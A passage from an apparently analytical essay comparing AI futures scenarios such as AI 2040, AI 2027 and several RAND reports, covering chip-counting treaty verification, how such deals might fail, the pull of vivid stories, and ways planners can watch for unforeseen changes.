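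The plan's designers did look for conditions in which the deal would fail. As Alexander explains, the countries might fall out, as they have over earlier arms control treaties. A country might also use the roughly 1.5% of chips that inspectors couldn't find to build a dangerous AI in secret, though the team thinks that would take more than a decade. Or training might become so cheap that nobody could monitor it. These dangers grow with time, so the plan aims to finish the main safety work within a decade or two.

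The plan also covers what should happen if the deal fails. If it broke down after several years, the countries would resume racing with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power as before. Kokotajlo therefore wants any data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if it fails. This is sensible in principle, but a government that had just decided to race would have a strong reason to protect its data centres, so the other side would need some way to enforce the rule.

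A planner who thinks the whole story is unlikely can still use parts of it. Devices that let one country check what another's data centres are doing would be useful for a much weaker treaty, and Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion. Governments could also track chips and protect whistleblowers without a grand bargain with China.

It is less clear what harm the plan would do if AI progressed slowly. A reader of Astral Codex Ten raised this question because the best preparations for superintelligence may differ from those for a normal technology. Alexander writes that if AI brings only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and none of this really matters. But strict limits on AI research would still matter in that world because they would delay useful products, and the plan's supporters should estimate that loss.

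The studies are all vulnerable to advances in training efficiency. Pavel and colleagues say that a breakthrough in cheap training could spread AGI development to many groups. The MIRI team thinks sabotage is a credible threat partly because training the best systems takes many thousands of advanced chips, and *AI 2040* relies on inspectors finding nearly all of those chips. If training a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips today and training becomes three times as efficient every year, the same system would take only about 400 chips in five years. Anyone whose plan depends on counting chips should track how many it takes to reach a given level of ability.

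*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also published by RAND, offers a more flexible strategy. It argues that the United States should prioritise avoiding disaster whatever course AGI takes, and keep as many options open as possible. The strategy isn't designed to win the race to AGI or to slow progress towards it. This is attractive if ordinary precautions can make every course tolerable. But if the MIRI team is right that only a halt makes the risk acceptable, no plan is robust without one, and planners would do better to work on making a halt possible.

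### Vivid stories and missing changes

Detailed scenarios can seem more likely than they are. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen. The second group gave the higher probability, although the chance of both events can't exceed the chance of one of them. A ten-step scenario in which each step has an 80% chance of following from the last has about an 11% chance of coming true.

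Readers can also remember a date and forget how uncertain it was. *AI 2027* aimed for accuracy but presented its scenario as one of many possible futures. A note added in November 2025 explained that the team didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive, and that 2027 had been their most likely single year at the time of publication. A planner who treated 2027 as a deadline would have misunderstood the forecast.

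Without vivid scenarios, planners may dismiss strange possibilities too quickly. Pavel and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A detailed story makes a strange possibility familiar enough to take seriously. Giving each story a rough probability, or writing several that conflict, should make it harder to believe too much in any one.

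RAND also turns its scenarios into exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which someone plays the National Security Advisor and participants face a crisis that is also a signpost on the way to a world transformed by AI. This can show whether officials would know what to do when the signpost appeared, which is hard to learn from a written scenario.

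The most serious objection is that the scenarios may all omit the change that matters. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office, builds five stories from six uncertainties. Even if each uncertainty had only two outcomes, there would be 64 combinations, so most would be missing. CFG, a European think tank, uses two variables, the speed of progress and how concentrated AI development is, and gives each of its five scenarios two endings. RAND's eight scenarios also depend on concentration. The overlap may mean that concentration is important, or just that scenario writers talk to the same experts. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that they interviewed mainly AI specialists and may have inherited those specialists' blind spots.

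*AI 2040* may have a gap of this kind. Besides its main plan, it sketches four alternatives, which Timewell summarises as sabotaging China, spending some of America's lead on safety, racing at full speed and halting indefinitely. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the US government might take over the AI companies, arguing that the law already allows this and that it would be popular with voters who dislike the companies. A takeover would ruin the charity's plan A, and a charity that tested its plan only against the scenarios in *AI 2040* could easily miss that possibility.

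Adding more scenarios helps a little, but planners can also watch for damage without knowing what will cause it. The water agency tracked the gap between supply and demand, which would have widened whether from drought, population growth or something nobody had thought of. Every three months, the charity could likewise count how many of its specialists still have access to the leading AI systems. If the number fell sharply, the charity would know to reconsider plan A, even if the cause were a bankruptcy or a spy scandal. The warning would come only after the damage had begun, so the charity would still need enough money in reserve to do something else.
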